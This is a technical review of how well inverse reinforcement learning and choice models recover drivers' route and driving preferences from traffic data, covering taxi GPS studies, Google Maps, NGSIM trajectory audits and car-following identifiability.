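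Suppose a ring road always takes 20 minutes. A bridge takes 10 minutes when empty and another 10 if everyone uses it. If each minute has a weight of −0.2 and $s$ is the share of drivers on the bridge, then

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=0.2\,\big(20-10-10s\big).$$

The solution is that 66% of drivers take the bridge, which then saves them 3.4 minutes. An analyst who uses the actual travel times recovers the weight of 0.2 per minute saved, but one who uses the empty-road times believes that drivers save 10 minutes and estimates 0.07. The lower estimate depends on the traffic as well as the drivers' preferences, so it would be wrong in a town with a wider bridge.

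A similar problem arises with tolls. If the authority charges a toll that lowers utility by 1, the bridge's share falls to 50%. An analyst who assumes that travel times stay the same would forecast 42%, leaving out the drivers who return once the bridge is quieter. An analyst who sees the fall to 50% and makes the same assumption would estimate the toll's effect on utility as 0.67 instead of 1.

Measuring the actual travel times doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose drivers in a second town like their bridge for its view, and the view is worth 1 unit of utility. The bridge then attracts 80% of the traffic and saves only 2 minutes. More people use the bridge than in the first town, although it saves them less time. If the analyst doesn't know about the view, a fit to the two towns gives a weight of −0.52 per minute saved, which would mean that drivers prefer longer trips.

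The analyst therefore needs changes in travel time that are unrelated to drivers' tastes, such as those caused by roadworks on the ring road. When forecasting the effects of a toll or a closure, the analyst must also recalculate everyone's routes and travel times until the two are consistent. The transport studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed offer little evidence on this feedback. One recent example gave simulated drivers a memory and reproduced some patterns of day-to-day route switching, but only in stylised congestion experiments.

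## What fits to routes and vehicle trajectories have found

Researchers who fit weights to traffic data usually set some trips aside and check how well the model predicts them. According to Tran and colleagues, this check measures how well the model predicts the same kind of people on the same roads. To learn whether the weights are right, a researcher needs either simulated data with known weights or a real change, such as a new toll, whose effects the model has to predict without refitting. The fits below are mainly tested on trips that were set aside, so evidence that their weights are right has to come from other details of each study.

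### What the Pittsburgh accuracy figures measure

For their 2008 study, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They divided the traces into about 13,000 trips, using the length of each stop to decide where a trip ended. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, they used a fifth of the rest for fitting and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

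Each route had 22 features: the miles on each type of road, in each speed band and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The fit was pooled, with one set of weights for all 25 drivers. The choice set contained only reasonably good routes.

Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end. The first score is the share of the route's distance that the prediction matched, and the second is the share of trips on which the prediction matched at least 90% of the distance.

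| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| One choice at a time, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model matched 79% of the distance travelled, which does not mean it predicted 79% of trips correctly. On 47% of trips, it got more than a tenth of the distance wrong. The fastest-route model, which has no fitted weights, matched 72% of the distance, so the maximum-entropy model's 22 weights added about 6 percentage points.

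Ziebart and colleagues also report that the recorded routes have an average log-probability of −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the model that treats choices one at a time, or typical probabilities of about 1 in 940 and 1 in 2,700. These figures are for the training trips according to the paper's text but for withheld trips according to the table's caption, so it is unclear whether they test prediction.

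The study doesn't test the weights themselves. Ziebart and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by expressing the weights in seconds. They assume that, to a driver, a mile of interstate counts only as the 55 seconds it takes at 65 miles per hour. On this scale, every extra road segment adds a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made of many short roads. If taxi drivers also like interstates because they are easy to drive on, a mile of interstate should count as less than 55 seconds, and all the other weights are too high. The predicted routes would be the same either way, because they don't depend on the unit used for the weights.

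### Neural rewards for Shanghai taxis

A neural network can represent preferences that a weighted sum can't, such as a dislike of small roads that fades near the destination. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) fits a neural-network reward to taxi routes in Shanghai using adversarial IRL, the classifier-based method from Fu, Luo and Levine.

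The data were GPS traces from six days in April 2015, limited to trips with a passenger in a district with 712 road links. On trips of fewer than 15 links, about 80% of drivers took the shortest path and the models hardly differed. Zhao and Liang therefore kept only the 24,470 longer trips. The features were the length and class of each link, the direction of each turn, and facts about the rest of the trip, such as the shortest remaining distance to the destination.

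Zhao and Liang's model predicted routes better than recursive logit and a standard logit model that chose among the five shortest paths. It also did best on destinations that were absent from the training data. With 10,000 training trips, its average edit distance was 0.228. Edit distance is the number of links one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the predicted route into a recorded one, divided by the recorded route's length. Where the test data contained several routes between the same two points, Zhao and Liang compared the prediction with the most similar one, which gives a better score than comparing it with a random trip.

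The reward may not explain much of this performance. Behaviour cloning, which has no reward, did far worse on unseen destinations with 100 or 1,000 training trips, but about as well with 10,000. When Zhao and Liang removed the features that describe the rest of the trip, the edit distance rose to 0.829, and simulated taxis often drove in circles without arriving. Recursive logit doesn't need these features, because its value function already accounts for the rest of the route.

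There is also a theoretical reason not to read this reward as a set of preferences. It depends on the direction of the turn, and so on the action. Kang's result, described earlier, implies that with such a reward, adversarial IRL on a road network recovers only the logarithm of each action's probability, which doesn't determine a reward. Zhao and Liang's analysis of which features matter most is therefore better read as showing what predicts the next turn.

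In that analysis, the remaining distance matters most. Drivers also appear to prefer main roads and to dislike turns, especially left turns. But the features don't include travel time, and Zhao and Liang point out that left turns usually involve a longer wait where traffic keeps to the right, so the apparent dislike of left turns may be a dislike of delay. In a recursive logit model fitted to the same data with different features, the most important feature is whether a link is a "living street". Living streets often have low speed limits, so this weight may also reflect travel time.

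### A separate number for every road

The largest published fit comes from Google. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used 110 million training trips on a road network with about 200 million states. The training trips came from two weeks of navigation by app users, and the model was tested on another 10 million trips from different dates. The features included predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type.

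They compared the fitted rewards with two simpler rules. One picks the fastest route, and the other adds hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The main score is strict, since a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the whole recorded route. These are the results for nine metropolitan areas, using Barnes and colleagues' own estimator for the last three rows:

| Reward | Cars: exact matches | Two-wheelers: exact matches |
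|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Fitted weighted sum | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Neural network and a number for every link | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Worldwide, the largest model matched 49.6% of car routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-set penalties. This difference of 6.8 percentage points is the reported 16% gain. The gain for cars ranged from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto. The 24% gain is for two-wheelers, for which worldwide data were not available.

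The weighted sum has 3,900 parameters, because each region of the world has its own weights. The neural network has 144,000. The last reward in the table adds a separate number for every link in the road graph, bringing the total to 360 million parameters, or more than three for every training trip. For cars, these per-link numbers account for more than half of the improvement over the hand-set penalties. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network added less than one percentage point.

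Fitting a separate number to each link shows which roads people use, but not what they like about them. Barnes and colleagues give an example from Nottingham, where the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large bonus for it. The bonus corrects for the map error and doesn't measure a preference for any feature of the road. Such numbers improve the app's directions, but they can't help predict how drivers would respond to a new road, which has no number yet.

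Giving every link its own number also brings back the full ambiguity of shaping, since the numbers can absorb any shaping term without changing the predicted routes. Barnes and colleagues penalise the absolute size of the numbers, which favours solutions in which most of them are zero. This is a sensible guard against overfitting, but the penalty then partly determines the fitted numbers.

Another problem with learning preferences from this fit is that the drivers were using the app's navigation, so some of them will have followed the route it suggested. To that extent, the fit recovers the costs that the app was already using. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

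The estimator mattered much less than the form of the reward. Barnes and colleagues' own method considers every route for the next ten steps and assumes the best route after that. It falls between maximum entropy and the one-choice-at-a-time model. With the largest reward, the three methods matched 50.3%, 50.1% and 49.9% of car routes. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in this mixed way. A difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence for that, especially as they used a significance threshold of 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05. Their method's speed advantage is much clearer, since it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy.

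A model can also match many routes but give poor probabilities. With their estimator, a reward made up only of per-link numbers matched 49.3% of car routes, compared with 45.5% for the weighted sum. But it gave the recorded routes an average log-probability of −26.7, compared with −3.9 for the weighted sum. Accurate probabilities matter to a road authority that wants to know how traffic will divide between routes, whereas an app that recommends one route needs only the route with the highest reward.

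Tran and colleagues recommend a compromise that uses a weighted sum for the features that matter to policy, such as time and cost, and adds a learned term for everything else. The learned term needs a penalty or similar restriction, because otherwise it can take over the effect of time or cost and make the weights meaningless.

### Shared and personal weights on a freeway

Weights on comfort and closeness have to come from records of how people drive, because routes show only where they go. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) describes a 2015 method by Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard for fitting individual driving styles. For each set of weights, the method finds the single best smooth path and compares its feature totals with the driver's, which avoids a sum over all possible trajectories. However, doubling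 every weight leaves the best path unchanged, so the comparison cannot determine the noise scale. Huang and colleagues also object that drivers make mistakes and may have several equally good options.

Huang and colleagues instead compared each recorded manoeuvre with about 30 candidate trajectories. Each candidate is a smooth five-second curve that stays in the lane or moves to a neighbouring one, and ends within 5 metres per second of its starting speed. The recordings cover 15 minutes of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 and come from the public NGSIM dataset.

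The features were speed, forward and sideways acceleration, forward jerk, closeness to the cars in front and behind, collisions, and the braking that the manoeuvre would force on other drivers. Closeness is $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the gap in seconds, so a one-second gap gives 0.37 and a two-second gap gives 0.14.

Two modelling choices by Huang and colleagues limit what the weights can mean. They set the weight on collisions to −10 by hand because this predicted better than estimating it. Recorded drivers hardly ever collide, so the data could show that the penalty is large but not how large. They also replaced each recorded path with a smooth curve between the same start and end, because the noisy recordings didn't resemble any candidate path. The weights on acceleration and jerk therefore describe the curve, which may be smoother than the driver's actual motion.

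They then fitted separate weights to each of 100 cars, half of which changed lanes, and one shared set of weights to 150 clips from 20 cars. The error is the distance between the car's actual position after five seconds and the position predicted by the closest of the three most probable candidate trajectories.

| | Clips used for fitting | Test clips | Test clips, with other cars' movements forecast |
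|---|---|---|---|
| Personal weights | 1.57 m | 2.07 m | 2.32 m |
| Shared weights | 2.23 m | 2.68 m | 2.72 m |

Both versions had lower errors than a standard model of car-following and lane changes (4.50 metres) and an assumption of constant velocity (4.99 metres). But the fitted models had three attempts at each clip, while the alternatives had only one.

The measured advantage of personal weights is probably also too large. Each car was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues divided its path into 50 five-second clips, so neighbouring clips must overlap by about four seconds. They fitted the weights on 35 clips picked at random and tested them on the other 15, so almost every test clip overlaps with clips used to fit that car's personal weights. This overlap helped the shared weights much less. It would be fairer to fit on the first half of each car's path and test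 on the second.

Even with this overlap, the error rose slightly more from the fitting clips to the test clips with personal weights (0.49 metres) than with shared weights (0.45 metres). The last column of the table gives the errors when a model forecasts the other cars' movements, as a self-driving car would have to. Personal weights still have the lower error there, but their advantage shrinks from 0.62 to 0.41 metres.

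Each personal fit estimates seven weights from a minute of driving, which contains only about twelve separate five-second periods. Huang and colleagues report that most drivers gave high importance to keeping their distance from vehicles in front and behind, while the other weights varied. In one case, the fitted weights implied that the driver cared more about speed than comfort and disliked making others brake. The model gave a probability of nearly 75% to an overtaking move into the right lane, which the driver did make. This example shows that the weights can describe a manoeuvre in readable terms, but not that the driver would have the same weights the next morning or behind a different car.

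The Shanghai taxi data provide somewhat better evidence of lasting differences between drivers, because they include many trips by the same vehicle. Zhao and Liang took the 50 drivers with the most trips and had their model learn a short list of numbers for each one. The edit distance on test trips fell from 0.245 to 0.223, and recorded routes became about 40% more probable. The improvement may come from differences in the drivers' tastes or in which streets they know.

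### Why fitted weights needed changing

Researchers can also test fitted weights by using them to control a vehicle. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* reports such a test with two simulated single-seat electric vehicles. Ten pairs of people who knew each other had driven real ones around an office floor while talking. The corridors were between 2.24 and 2.60 metres wide, and cones were in the way in about half of the 409 minutes of recordings.

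The utility function penalises deviations from preferred values. For example, the drivers usually stayed about 1.4 metres apart, so the model penalises being closer or further apart. Some preferred values depend on the bend of the path or the distance to an obstacle. The researchers used maximum-entropy IRL only for the weights and derived the preferred values separately. They also fixed the importance of the partner's utility at half of the total, so the study doesn't measure how considerate the drivers were.

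The researchers fitted the weights to 900 moments from the recordings. At each moment, the planner generated a set of possible three-second movements, and the one closest to what the driver did counted as the driver's choice. The researchers drew a quarter of the moments from slow driving because the drivers were nearly always at cruising speed, and a fit to cruising alone would have produced no penalty for standing still.

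The model ranked these movements well for pairs left out of the fit, with the average rank of 0.898 reported earlier. The log-likelihood of −4.774 for random choice corresponds to typically about 120 candidates, so about a dozen usually ranked above the one the driver chose.

With equal weights on all the features, the model's mean log-likelihood was already −3.786, and fitting the weights raised it to −3.346. About 70% of the improvement over chance therefore came from the choice of features, their preferred values and their units, rather than from fitting the weights. The test on left-out pairs shows that the model's predictions carry over to new people in the same corridors. It is much weaker evidence that each weight is right, because the model also predicts fairly well with quite different weights.

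Nevertheless, the researchers changed several of the fitted weights before running the planner. They explain that a fit to single moments can't reveal effects that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or one of them spinning in place. For example, if the weights made a vehicle drift sideways by one centimetre every three seconds, the drift would hardly affect how the model ranks three-second movements, but it would add up to more than half a metre over a simulated run of 170 seconds.

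In the recordings, each choice also starts from a position that a human driver had reached. Once the planner is in control, its own earlier decisions determine where it starts, and it can end up in positions that no recorded driver reached. This method infers a reward, yet it shares the weakness of behaviour cloning described at the beginning. Fitting a reward avoids the problem only if the fit accounts for what happens after the three seconds.

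The table gives one weight for each feature, from 0.53 for the partner's bearing to 6.00 for the vehicle's position across the corridor. It doesn't show which weights the researchers changed, or by how much. The published weights are therefore settings for a working planner, and a reader can't treat them as measurements of what the drivers wanted.

A further test at 300 recorded moments measured the distance between the end of the planner's chosen movement and the driver's actual position three seconds later. The results were less favourable to the planner than the ranks were. Its average error was 1.65 metres, against 2.01 for a random choice and 2.30 for a version of the planner that ignored the partner. The best candidate in the choice set missed by 1.06 metres on average but by a median of only 0.26, so the set sometimes contained nothing close to what the driver did. The planner got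 about 39% of the way from random choice to the best possible result.

In complete simulated runs, the pair stayed side by side for longer than human drivers had. Without cones, they did so for 81% of the time in one direction and 92% in the other, compared with 53% and 56% for human drivers. With cones, the figures were 61% and 69%, compared with 34% and 36%. The vehicles hit nothing in 48 runs, but they also followed fixed safety rules that blocked unsafe moves whatever the weights were.

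The simulated pair did the task better than the people and resembled them in speed, but its sideways separation and the distance between its vehicles along the route were outside the range of variation between human pairs. The people had alternated every few seconds between riding abreast, with a median sideways separation of 1.41 metres, and riding on a close diagonal, with a separation of 0.65 metres. The model has a single preferred separation, so the simulated vehicles settled between the two, at about 1.16 metres.

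This is again the problem of pooling different tastes, but here the variation is within each pair. All ten pairs spent between 38% and 60% of their time in the close formation, so giving each pair its own weights would not have helped. The researchers conclude that the model needs two formations and a rule for switching between them, which the data don't supply.

The vehicles' speed limiter made a constraint look like a preference. It capped their speed at 1.24 metres per second, and the drivers often reached that limit. Their median speeds gave a preferred speed of 1.09 metres per second, which the researchers judged too low because drivers who wanted to go faster couldn't. They instead set the preferred speed on straight sections to the limit. The drivers may have preferred to go even faster, but we can't tell from recordings of these vehicles.

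### Where the evidence is strong and where it is thin

Tran and colleagues searched the literature on route and activity choice up to August 2026 and graded what the studies had shown. Their review is selective, and they make no claim to have found everything. They consider the evidence strongest in four areas:

- planning on very large road networks
- learning rewards that depend on the context of a trip
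- inferring routes from incomplete records
- generating realistic daily schedules.

The Shanghai study is their main example of the second. For incomplete records, they cite Mai and colleagues (2023), who add up the probabilities of all the feasible ways to fill a gap in a route, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the missing part. The method depends on the right model of route choice and can't correct for trips that are missing altogether.

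They label the Google study emerging evidence because they cite it as a preprint and because outsiders can't examine its data. The first reason is out of date, since a peer-reviewed conference published the study in 2024. The second still applies, because Barnes and colleagues say privacy requirements prevent them from releasing the trip data.

Tran and colleagues also warn that randomly dividing trips into training and test sets is often not enough, because the same person, destination or nearby road can appear in both and make a model seem to generalise better than it does. They recommend leaving out whole groups of travellers, destinations, periods or networks, depending on what the model is supposed to do. The side-by-side study did this for people and the Shanghai study for destinations. Huang and colleagues' overlapping clips are an extreme case of training and test sets sharing data.

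These studies provide little evidence that fitted rewards work on other road networks. The Google study includes one relevant test, in which Barnes and colleagues fitted rewards in five areas and tested each in the other four. Accuracy fell by about 2.5% on average. The largest fall was 9.1%, for a reward fitted in Barcelona and tested in Syracuse, while the reward fitted in Syracuse lost only 0.2% in Barcelona. Barnes and colleagues attribute the losses to local differences in preferences. The losses may also reflect differences in the roads or in map quality, which a local fit absorbs just as it absorbed the gate in Nottingham.

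There is even less evidence on real interventions. None of the twelve entries in Tran and colleagues' main table describes a test against an actual toll or road closure. Zhao and Liang removed a road from their map of Shanghai and predicted the new routes, but they had no real closure to compare them with. The predictions looked reasonable, but this was partly guaranteed because the model's most important feature is the shortest remaining distance, which the researchers recalculated for the changed map.

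Tran and colleagues want researchers to fit models before a change, such as a toll, and then test them without refitting on what people do afterwards. They add that even a successful forecast would not by itself show whether the toll had made drivers better or worse off.

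## How far traffic data can calibrate the weights

Calibrating a model means choosing its parameters so that its output fits recorded data. For a weight on comfort or closeness, this usually starts with video of traffic. Software finds each car in each frame and converts its position into metres. An analyst then calculates speeds and accelerations, turns them into features, decides what else the driver could have done, and fits the weights. Every step introduces errors, some of which can change the sign of a weight.

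### From positions to accelerations

A camera records where a car is, not how hard it is braking. The usual estimate of acceleration compares three successive positions:

$$a(t)=\frac{x(t+dt)-2x(t)+x(t-dt)}{dt^2}.$$

Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, calculate how differencing positions to get acceleration amplifies measurement error. If position errors are independent from frame to frame and have standard deviation $\sigma_x$, the error in acceleration is $\sqrt6\,\sigma_x/dt^2$, where $dt$ is the time between frames. At ten frames a second, a position error of 0.1 metres becomes an acceleration error of about 24 m/s², more than twice the hardest braking most cars can manage. Differencing once more to get jerk gives an error of about 450 m/s³. A higher frame rate increases the error because $dt$ is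 smaller. At 24 frames a second, the same 0.1 metres gives an acceleration error of about 141 m/s².

In practice a tracking error often persists for several frames, and the part that stays the same cancels in the subtraction, but the remaining error is still large. In the first NGSIM release, Thiemann and colleagues found that two thirds of the accelerations exceeded 3 m/s² in magnitude. One driver seemed to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. In the later releases about 10% exceeded that limit, but the speeds clustered at values roughly 0.7 m/s apart. Thiemann and colleagues suspect that data processing before release caused the clustering.

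Analysts therefore have to smooth the data by replacing each value with an average of its neighbours. This mostly cancels random errors, but it also flattens real events. Suppose a driver brakes at 3 m/s² for one second. A two-second moving average makes the braking appear to last three seconds and peak at 1.5 m/s². If the comfort feature is squared acceleration, its total drops from 9 to 3.75.

Thiemann and colleagues say there is no general rule for choosing how much to smooth. They chose smoothing widths of 0.5 seconds for positions, 1 second for speeds and 4 seconds for accelerations, partly by looking for the point where more smoothing no longer quickly reduced the variance of acceleration. With the 4-second width, the one-second brake would peak at about 0.4 m/s², similar to the deceleration when a driver lifts a foot off the accelerator.

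In an IRL fit, the driver's path comes from a noisy recording, while the alternatives are usually clean curves generated by a computer. The fit then compares measured jerk with theoretical jerk, and smoothing does not shrink the comfort feature by the same proportion for every option. If it did, the damage would be limited. The fitted weight in the example would be 2.4 times as large, but predictions would stay the same for anyone who smoothed new data in the same way.

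The driver in the three-merge example shows how much this can matter. The true average jerk was 0.65. Suppose the analyst has the right jerk for each type of merge but gets the driver's average slightly wrong:

| Measured average jerk | Fitted dislike of delay | Fitted dislike of jerk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (too much smoothing) | 2.85 | 3.20 |
| 0.65 (correct) | 1.22 | 1.43 |
| 0.75 (leftover noise) | −0.43 | −0.29 |

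A 15% error in one direction more than doubles both weights, while the same error in the other direction implies that the driver prefers more delay and jerk. The example is unusually sensitive because its two features are strongly correlated, which the curvature test would show in advance, but delay and jerk would probably also be correlated at a real ramp.

Huang and colleagues replaced each recorded NGSIM path with a smooth curve because this mismatch remained even after they had smoothed the positions over two-second windows. Another option is to add realistic noise to the candidates and smooth both sets of paths in the same way. Whatever the method, researchers who report a comfort weight should refit it at several strengths of smoothing and show how much it changes.

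### What the audits found

Many driving studies rely on NGSIM, so several groups have audited it. In *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy*, Punzo and colleagues (2011) applied checks based on jerk, internal consistency and the frequencies in the motion to all the NGSIM databases. They wrote that traffic researchers had vastly underestimated the problem of data quality.

Such checks catch impossible motion but can miss plausible errors. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, point out that the 2011 audit compared the raw data with a reconstruction made from the same data, so it mainly tested consistency, not accuracy. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, found errors that no cleaning or interpolation of the released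 data could correct.

If they are right, choosing a filter carefully doesn't make a comfort weight fitted to NGSIM reliable. The recorded distances between cars are in doubt too. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduces drone recordings of German highways, reports that cars in the raw NGSIM data sometimes appear to collide when they didn't. It also cites earlier work in which researchers had to re-extract vehicles from the video by hand.

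Newer recordings look much better, although the evidence is again mostly about consistency. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) audits an aerial dataset from an expressway in Nanjing. Accelerations computed from the recorded speeds differed from the stored accelerations by 0.134 m/s² (root mean square), which is more than a quarter of the median acceleration in the data, 0.493 m/s². Only 0.046% of frames had accelerations beyond 8 m/s², but that limit is looser than the one Thiemann and colleagues used, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The stored accelerations were also smoother than the computed ones, which suggests that somebody filtered them before release. That filtering would affect any comfort weight fitted to these data.

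Better cameras haven't removed the need for smoothing. *Beyond Lanes* (2026), a study of traffic that doesn't keep to lanes, smooths all its video trajectories and cites several earlier findings that unsmoothed trajectories often give implausible accelerations. In the Songdo drone dataset from South Korea, about 2% of video segments had faults such as sudden drone movement or gaps in the recording, according to *Advanced computer vision for extracting georeferenced vehicle trajectories from drone imagery* (2024). For about 1% of segments, the repair split the video in two and gave the vehicles new identity numbers, so one driver can appear in the data as two.

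Zhang and colleagues compared the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset with independent recordings from a helicopter that followed driverless taxis around Phoenix. Most audits can't make such a comparison. The Waymo dataset contains 20-second clips from the sensors of self-driving cars. Waymo's software estimates each vehicle's position using later frames as well as earlier ones, which gives very smooth tracks. In queues at traffic lights, car-following and lane changes, the behaviour recorded from the helicopter fell outside the range in the Waymo data, which contained too few short gaps and too little abrupt braking.

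This evidence comes from automated cars recorded in different years and partly in different cities, and Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to smoothing. But the same software produced the tracks of the human drivers in the dataset. If those tracks contain too few short gaps, a closeness weight fitted to them would make the drivers look more cautious than they are.

Zhang and colleagues first measured the error in their own helicopter data by hand. They then used *simulation–extrapolation*, which adds extra noise in known amounts, records how the result changes, and projects the trend back to zero noise. An analyst could do the same with a weight fitted by IRL, but this requires a measured error distribution, which most public datasets don't include.

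### Traffic that never tests the driver

Perfect measurements wouldn't help if the recorded traffic never gave the driver a reason to reveal a preference. The best evidence on this comes from research on car-following models, which predict how a driver adjusts speed behind another car. A simple one is

$$\dot v = k_1\,(s-\tau v)+k_2\,(u-v),$$

where $\dot v$ is the follower's acceleration, $s$ the gap, $v$ the follower's speed and $u$ the leader's. The driver wants a gap of $\tau$ seconds. The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ say how strongly the driver corrects a wrong gap and a difference in speed.

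In steady traffic, the gap is already $\tau v$ and the speeds are equal, so both brackets are zero and the gains could have any value. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, examined this model and three others. They call a model *structurally identifiable* if perfect data would determine its parameters, and *practically identifiable* if a particular recording does. They found all four models structurally identifiable for almost all starting conditions.

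For the practical test, Wang and colleagues took one recording of a leader whose speed varied and searched for the two most different sets of parameters that would make the follower behave the same way. For the simple model they found values of $k_1$ of 0.001 and 1, a thousandfold difference. The reason is easy to check. The follower in their example started at exactly the desired gap, with $k_2=1/\tau$. If $e=s-\tau v$ is the error in the gap, these values give

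$$\dot e = -\tau k_1 e.$$

The error starts at zero and stays there even as the leader speeds up and slows down, so the driver never has to correct the gap.

That exact coincidence will be rare, but Wang and colleagues found that starting close to it is almost as bad. With a slightly different start, setting $k_1$ to 0.1 or to 1 gave gaps that differed by only about 27 centimetres (root mean square), while the best fits to real recordings have gap errors of a metre or more. Once they allowed for measurement error, none of the four models was practically identifiable. Their test looks for the worst case, so typical estimates may be better.

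Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, which has five parameters including a desired speed, to recordings of three drivers in Stuttgart city traffic. For two of the drivers, the estimated desired speed was about 250 km/h, the highest value the search allowed. These two never had an open road in their recordings, so any desired speed between 60 and 250 km/h fitted about equally well. The third driver had a short stretch without a car close ahead, and the fit gave a sensible estimate of 58 km/h.

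The parameters in these models describe behaviour and aren't utility weights. A driver may keep a gap of 1.3 seconds out of fear, habit or respect for the law, and no formula converts that number into a measure of how much the driver dislikes being close to the car ahead. But estimating weights also requires variation in the data. If every option available to a driver in a queue has nearly the same speed, the data can't determine the weight on speed, however many hours the analyst records.

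Near-crashes would tell us the most about how drivers avoid collisions, but they hardly ever happen. In the Nanjing data, the frames with accelerations beyond 8 m/s² add up to about 16 seconds out of more than nine hours of driving, and the audit classes them all as implausible. Because near-crashes are also the moments that look most like errors, cleaning the data is likely to delete some of them.

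How bad the model considers gaps shorter than those in the data then depends on the formula for closeness. Huang and colleagues use $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the gap in seconds. Another analyst might use $1/h$. Suppose both fit their weights to gaps between one and two seconds and agree on how much worse one second is than two. Going from one second to 0.2 seconds is 1.9 times as bad as going from two seconds to one under the first formula, and 8 times as bad under the second. Data from ordinary traffic can't show which is closer to the truth.

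### Half a minute per driver

Most cameras over a road record each driver only once and briefly. The Nanjing recordings average 33 seconds per vehicle. The German drone covers about 420 metres of highway, which a car at 108 km/h crosses in 14 seconds. Each recording also contains far fewer independent choices than frames. The average Nanjing vehicle appears in 790 frames, but its driver makes only six or seven decisions in that time if a manoeuvre takes five seconds.

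Kurtc and Treiber (2016), in *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models*, considered anything under 30 seconds too short for calibration. They used a reconstructed version of NGSIM from which others had removed many of the errors. After also dropping lane changes and the outermost lanes, they had 876 leader-follower pairs left from a dataset of 3,366 vehicles.

With separate parameters for each follower, the simulated cars missed the recorded gaps and speeds by 8.3% to 12.5%, depending on the model and the error measure. For simulated platoons of several cars behind one recorded leader, with a single set of parameters for all the simulated drivers, the errors ranged from 12.8% to 32.4%. The two models did about equally well, so a fit this close doesn't establish that a model's parameters describe anything real.

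Kurtc and Treiber used the increase to estimate how much drivers differ from one another. For gaps, the variance between drivers was 4.7 to 5.9 times the variance within a driver. For speeds, the ratio was only 0.6 to 0.7, because in dense traffic the car ahead sets the speed and the driver chooses only the gap. These ratios suggest that the weight on closeness would be the most promising one to fit separately for each driver.

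The ratio for gaps is probably too high, though. In a simulated platoon, the third car follows a simulated second car, so errors accumulate along the line even if the drivers are identical. The calculation counts this accumulation as differences between drivers. Kesting and Treiber had concluded from their three Stuttgart drivers that variation within a driver explains a large part of the error. One of these drivers stopped at three red lights in five minutes and left gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 metres.

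With only one recording per driver, their cross-test can't separate the driver's style from the effect of traffic. Parameters fitted to the third driver gave an error of 13.0% on that driver's own data, and 28.7% and 40.1% on the other two. The gap could reflect personal style, but the third recording was also the only one with some open road, and the second driver's parameters fitted all three recordings about equally well, with errors between 26% and 29%. Separating the two explanations would take repeated choices by the same person in different traffic.

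### What the camera leaves out

A trajectory doesn't include where the driver is going, whether they are late, what they are looking at or what they can see. Not knowing the destination can by itself badly distort an estimated weight. Suppose that moving to the left lane avoids two seconds of being close to another car, and every driver has a weight of −1 on each second. Drivers who are going straight on move left 88% of the time. For drivers who need the next exit, moving left also lowers utility by 4, so only 12% of them do it. If a fifth of the traffic is leaving, 73% of all drivers move left, and an analyst who doesn't know their destinations estimates the weight at −0.49. If half is leaving, the estimate is zero. A camera nearer an exit would therefore make the same drivers seem to care less about closeness.

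The recording can supply some of this missing information. If the exit is in view, the analyst can see who takes it. The analyst can also partly reconstruct drivers' sight lines, because the positions and sizes of the surrounding vehicles show whether a truck was blocking the view of a gap. The recording contains no comparable evidence of how urgent a trip was or how attentive the driver was.

Benac and colleagues' method can estimate how much missing information could matter. It looks for the smallest adjustment to a shared reward that would explain each trajectory. If the adjustment could take any form, an analyst could make it look as small as desired by giving it a larger coefficient in the reward. Benac and colleagues therefore build each adjustment from local bumps in the reward, centred on fixed points among the recorded situations, and hold the noise scale constant whenever they compare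 sizes.

The paper does not test the method on traffic, but at a merge it could show where drivers in apparently identical situations behave differently. If the adjustments were concentrated just before an exit, the most likely explanation would be that the drivers had different destinations, and adding a feature for destination should make the adjustments smaller.

However, the method can't recover the missing information, and it assumes that the people in the data are experts who act almost optimally. That is a reasonable starting point for doctors in intensive care, but for drivers it would mean treating every careless merge as evidence of something the camera missed.

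### The alternatives and the totals

Even with complete recordings, the analyst has to decide what the driver could have done instead. Huang and colleagues' candidate trajectories end within 5 m/s of the starting speed after five seconds, so their average deceleration is at most 1 m/s². No candidate closely matches a driver who brakes at 2 m/s² for five seconds. The analyst also can't learn from the fact that most drivers avoid hard braking, because hard braking isn't among the alternatives in the set. Adding it would probably raise the fitted penalty on acceleration, as adding the unused fourth merge raised both weights earlier.

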